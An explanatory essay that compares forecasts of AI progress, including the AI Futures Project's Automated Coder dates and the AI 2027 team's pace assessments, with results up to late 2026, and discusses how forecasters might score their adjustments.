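*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with about 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts also underestimated it, and AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. In 2025, the median LEAP expert expected AI to score 75% on the FrontierMath benchmark by 2030, but it reached 94% in September 2026. That month, AI also seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, though formal validation could take several years. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve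 a problem of that kind.

Todd's own forecasts were too slow. He placed them about halfway between the fast trend since 2024 and the slower one before it, and the fast trend continued. Kokotajlo made a similar mistake in December 2025, when he thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. He reasoned that companies couldn't keep expanding reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error, at the same rate.

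The AI Futures modellers' dates for the Automated Coder, after their adjustments, changed like this:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2030 | mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The AI Futures Project's forecasts mostly moved later during 2025, mainly because the project changed how it modelled research. In April 2026, it attributed the shift back towards earlier dates to faster growth in time horizons and the success of coding agents. Researchers at AI companies had been predicting earlier dates than the project, which had given their views only a little weight. The August forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Earlier forecasts left this unclear, so part of the change in August may come from defining the forecast differently.

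By November, all the modellers expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Lifland and colleagues report that even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance to the speedup that they inferred from METR's report on Anthropic. A miss like that should considerably reduce trust in the model. For example, someone who had given the model 80% of the weight, and the other 20% to a view that put the chance of such a speedup at 30%, should now give the model only about 35%. In the few runs that matched the speedup, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027, but selecting those runs doesn't correct any errors in the model's equations.

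In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thinks many forecasters were making updates they should have made earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration for months.

Lifland chose 2030 over his model's December 2028, and in both December 2025 and August 2026 he thought 2030 had turned out to be the better forecast. But if AI can automate all of AI research in 2027, it can also automate coding by then. Both dates would then be too late, and his correction would have made the forecast worse.

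### Grading AI 2027

The *AI 2027* team also compares events with its scenario. They estimate how far each measurable quantity has moved relative to the scenario, average the results to get a pace, and stretch the remaining timeline to match. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) dates the team's first assessment to February 2026, when they put the pace at about two-thirds. By August they put it at 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. They calculated that a pace of 75% would mean an Automated Coder in mid-2027 and a pace of 60% would mean early 2028. Both dates imply that the scenario reaches that milestone about 20 months after publication, so a pace of 90% would mean around February 2027.

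The average covers large differences between measures. One critic noted that in the first assessment, AI's speedup of research was only 17% of the predicted value, while benchmark scores and data centre construction raised the average. The authors replied in August that they had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario begins, which makes progress since then look slower. Revenue was ahead of the prediction. Todd notes that the scenario gave the largest AI company $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. The authors also dropped some older predictions from the August assessment, so part of the rise from two-thirds may come from this change.

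Parts of the scenario have not happened. In August, China had not merged its AI projects, and the leading companies were judged not yet secure against their own AI agents. But by November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to the pace of research, which had been far behind the scenario in the first assessment, was five months ahead of it. Naam disagrees with this assessment because company data on real research tasks show much shorter time horizons than the scenario predicted.

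*AI 2027* is among the most accurate forecasts in Todd's comparison, but this mostly supports judgement. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says the scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's own median when they started writing, so it didn't come from the published models. The model that the scenario's authors later considered much better gave later dates and has done worse on the evidence so far. Kokotajlo's intuition that coding automation was less than five years away has also held up better than the extra year he added to his model's date.

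Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues note in *AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario followed their most likely year, not their medians. Writing one detailed path also involves choices that have little to do with probability. Lifland gives the example of a dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening each month. An author who always writes the most likely month will never include the event, even though it has a 52% chance of happening within two years.

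This evidence covers less than two years, and the main question is still open because nobody has built an Automated Coder. The misses so far are also closely related, because if AI improves faster than expected, benchmark scores, revenue and time horizons will probably all beat their forecasts. Five misses in the same direction may therefore be little better than one as evidence about who forecasts well. A forecaster who always guesses early would look skilled while progress was accelerating, but foolish if it slowed.

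The modellers could learn more from their updates by scoring the model's output and the adjusted forecast separately. Both would need to include quantities that can be checked within months, such as coding uplift at the end of each quarter. After a few years, the modellers could see whether, and by how much, adjusting for unknown errors had made the forecasts more accurate.
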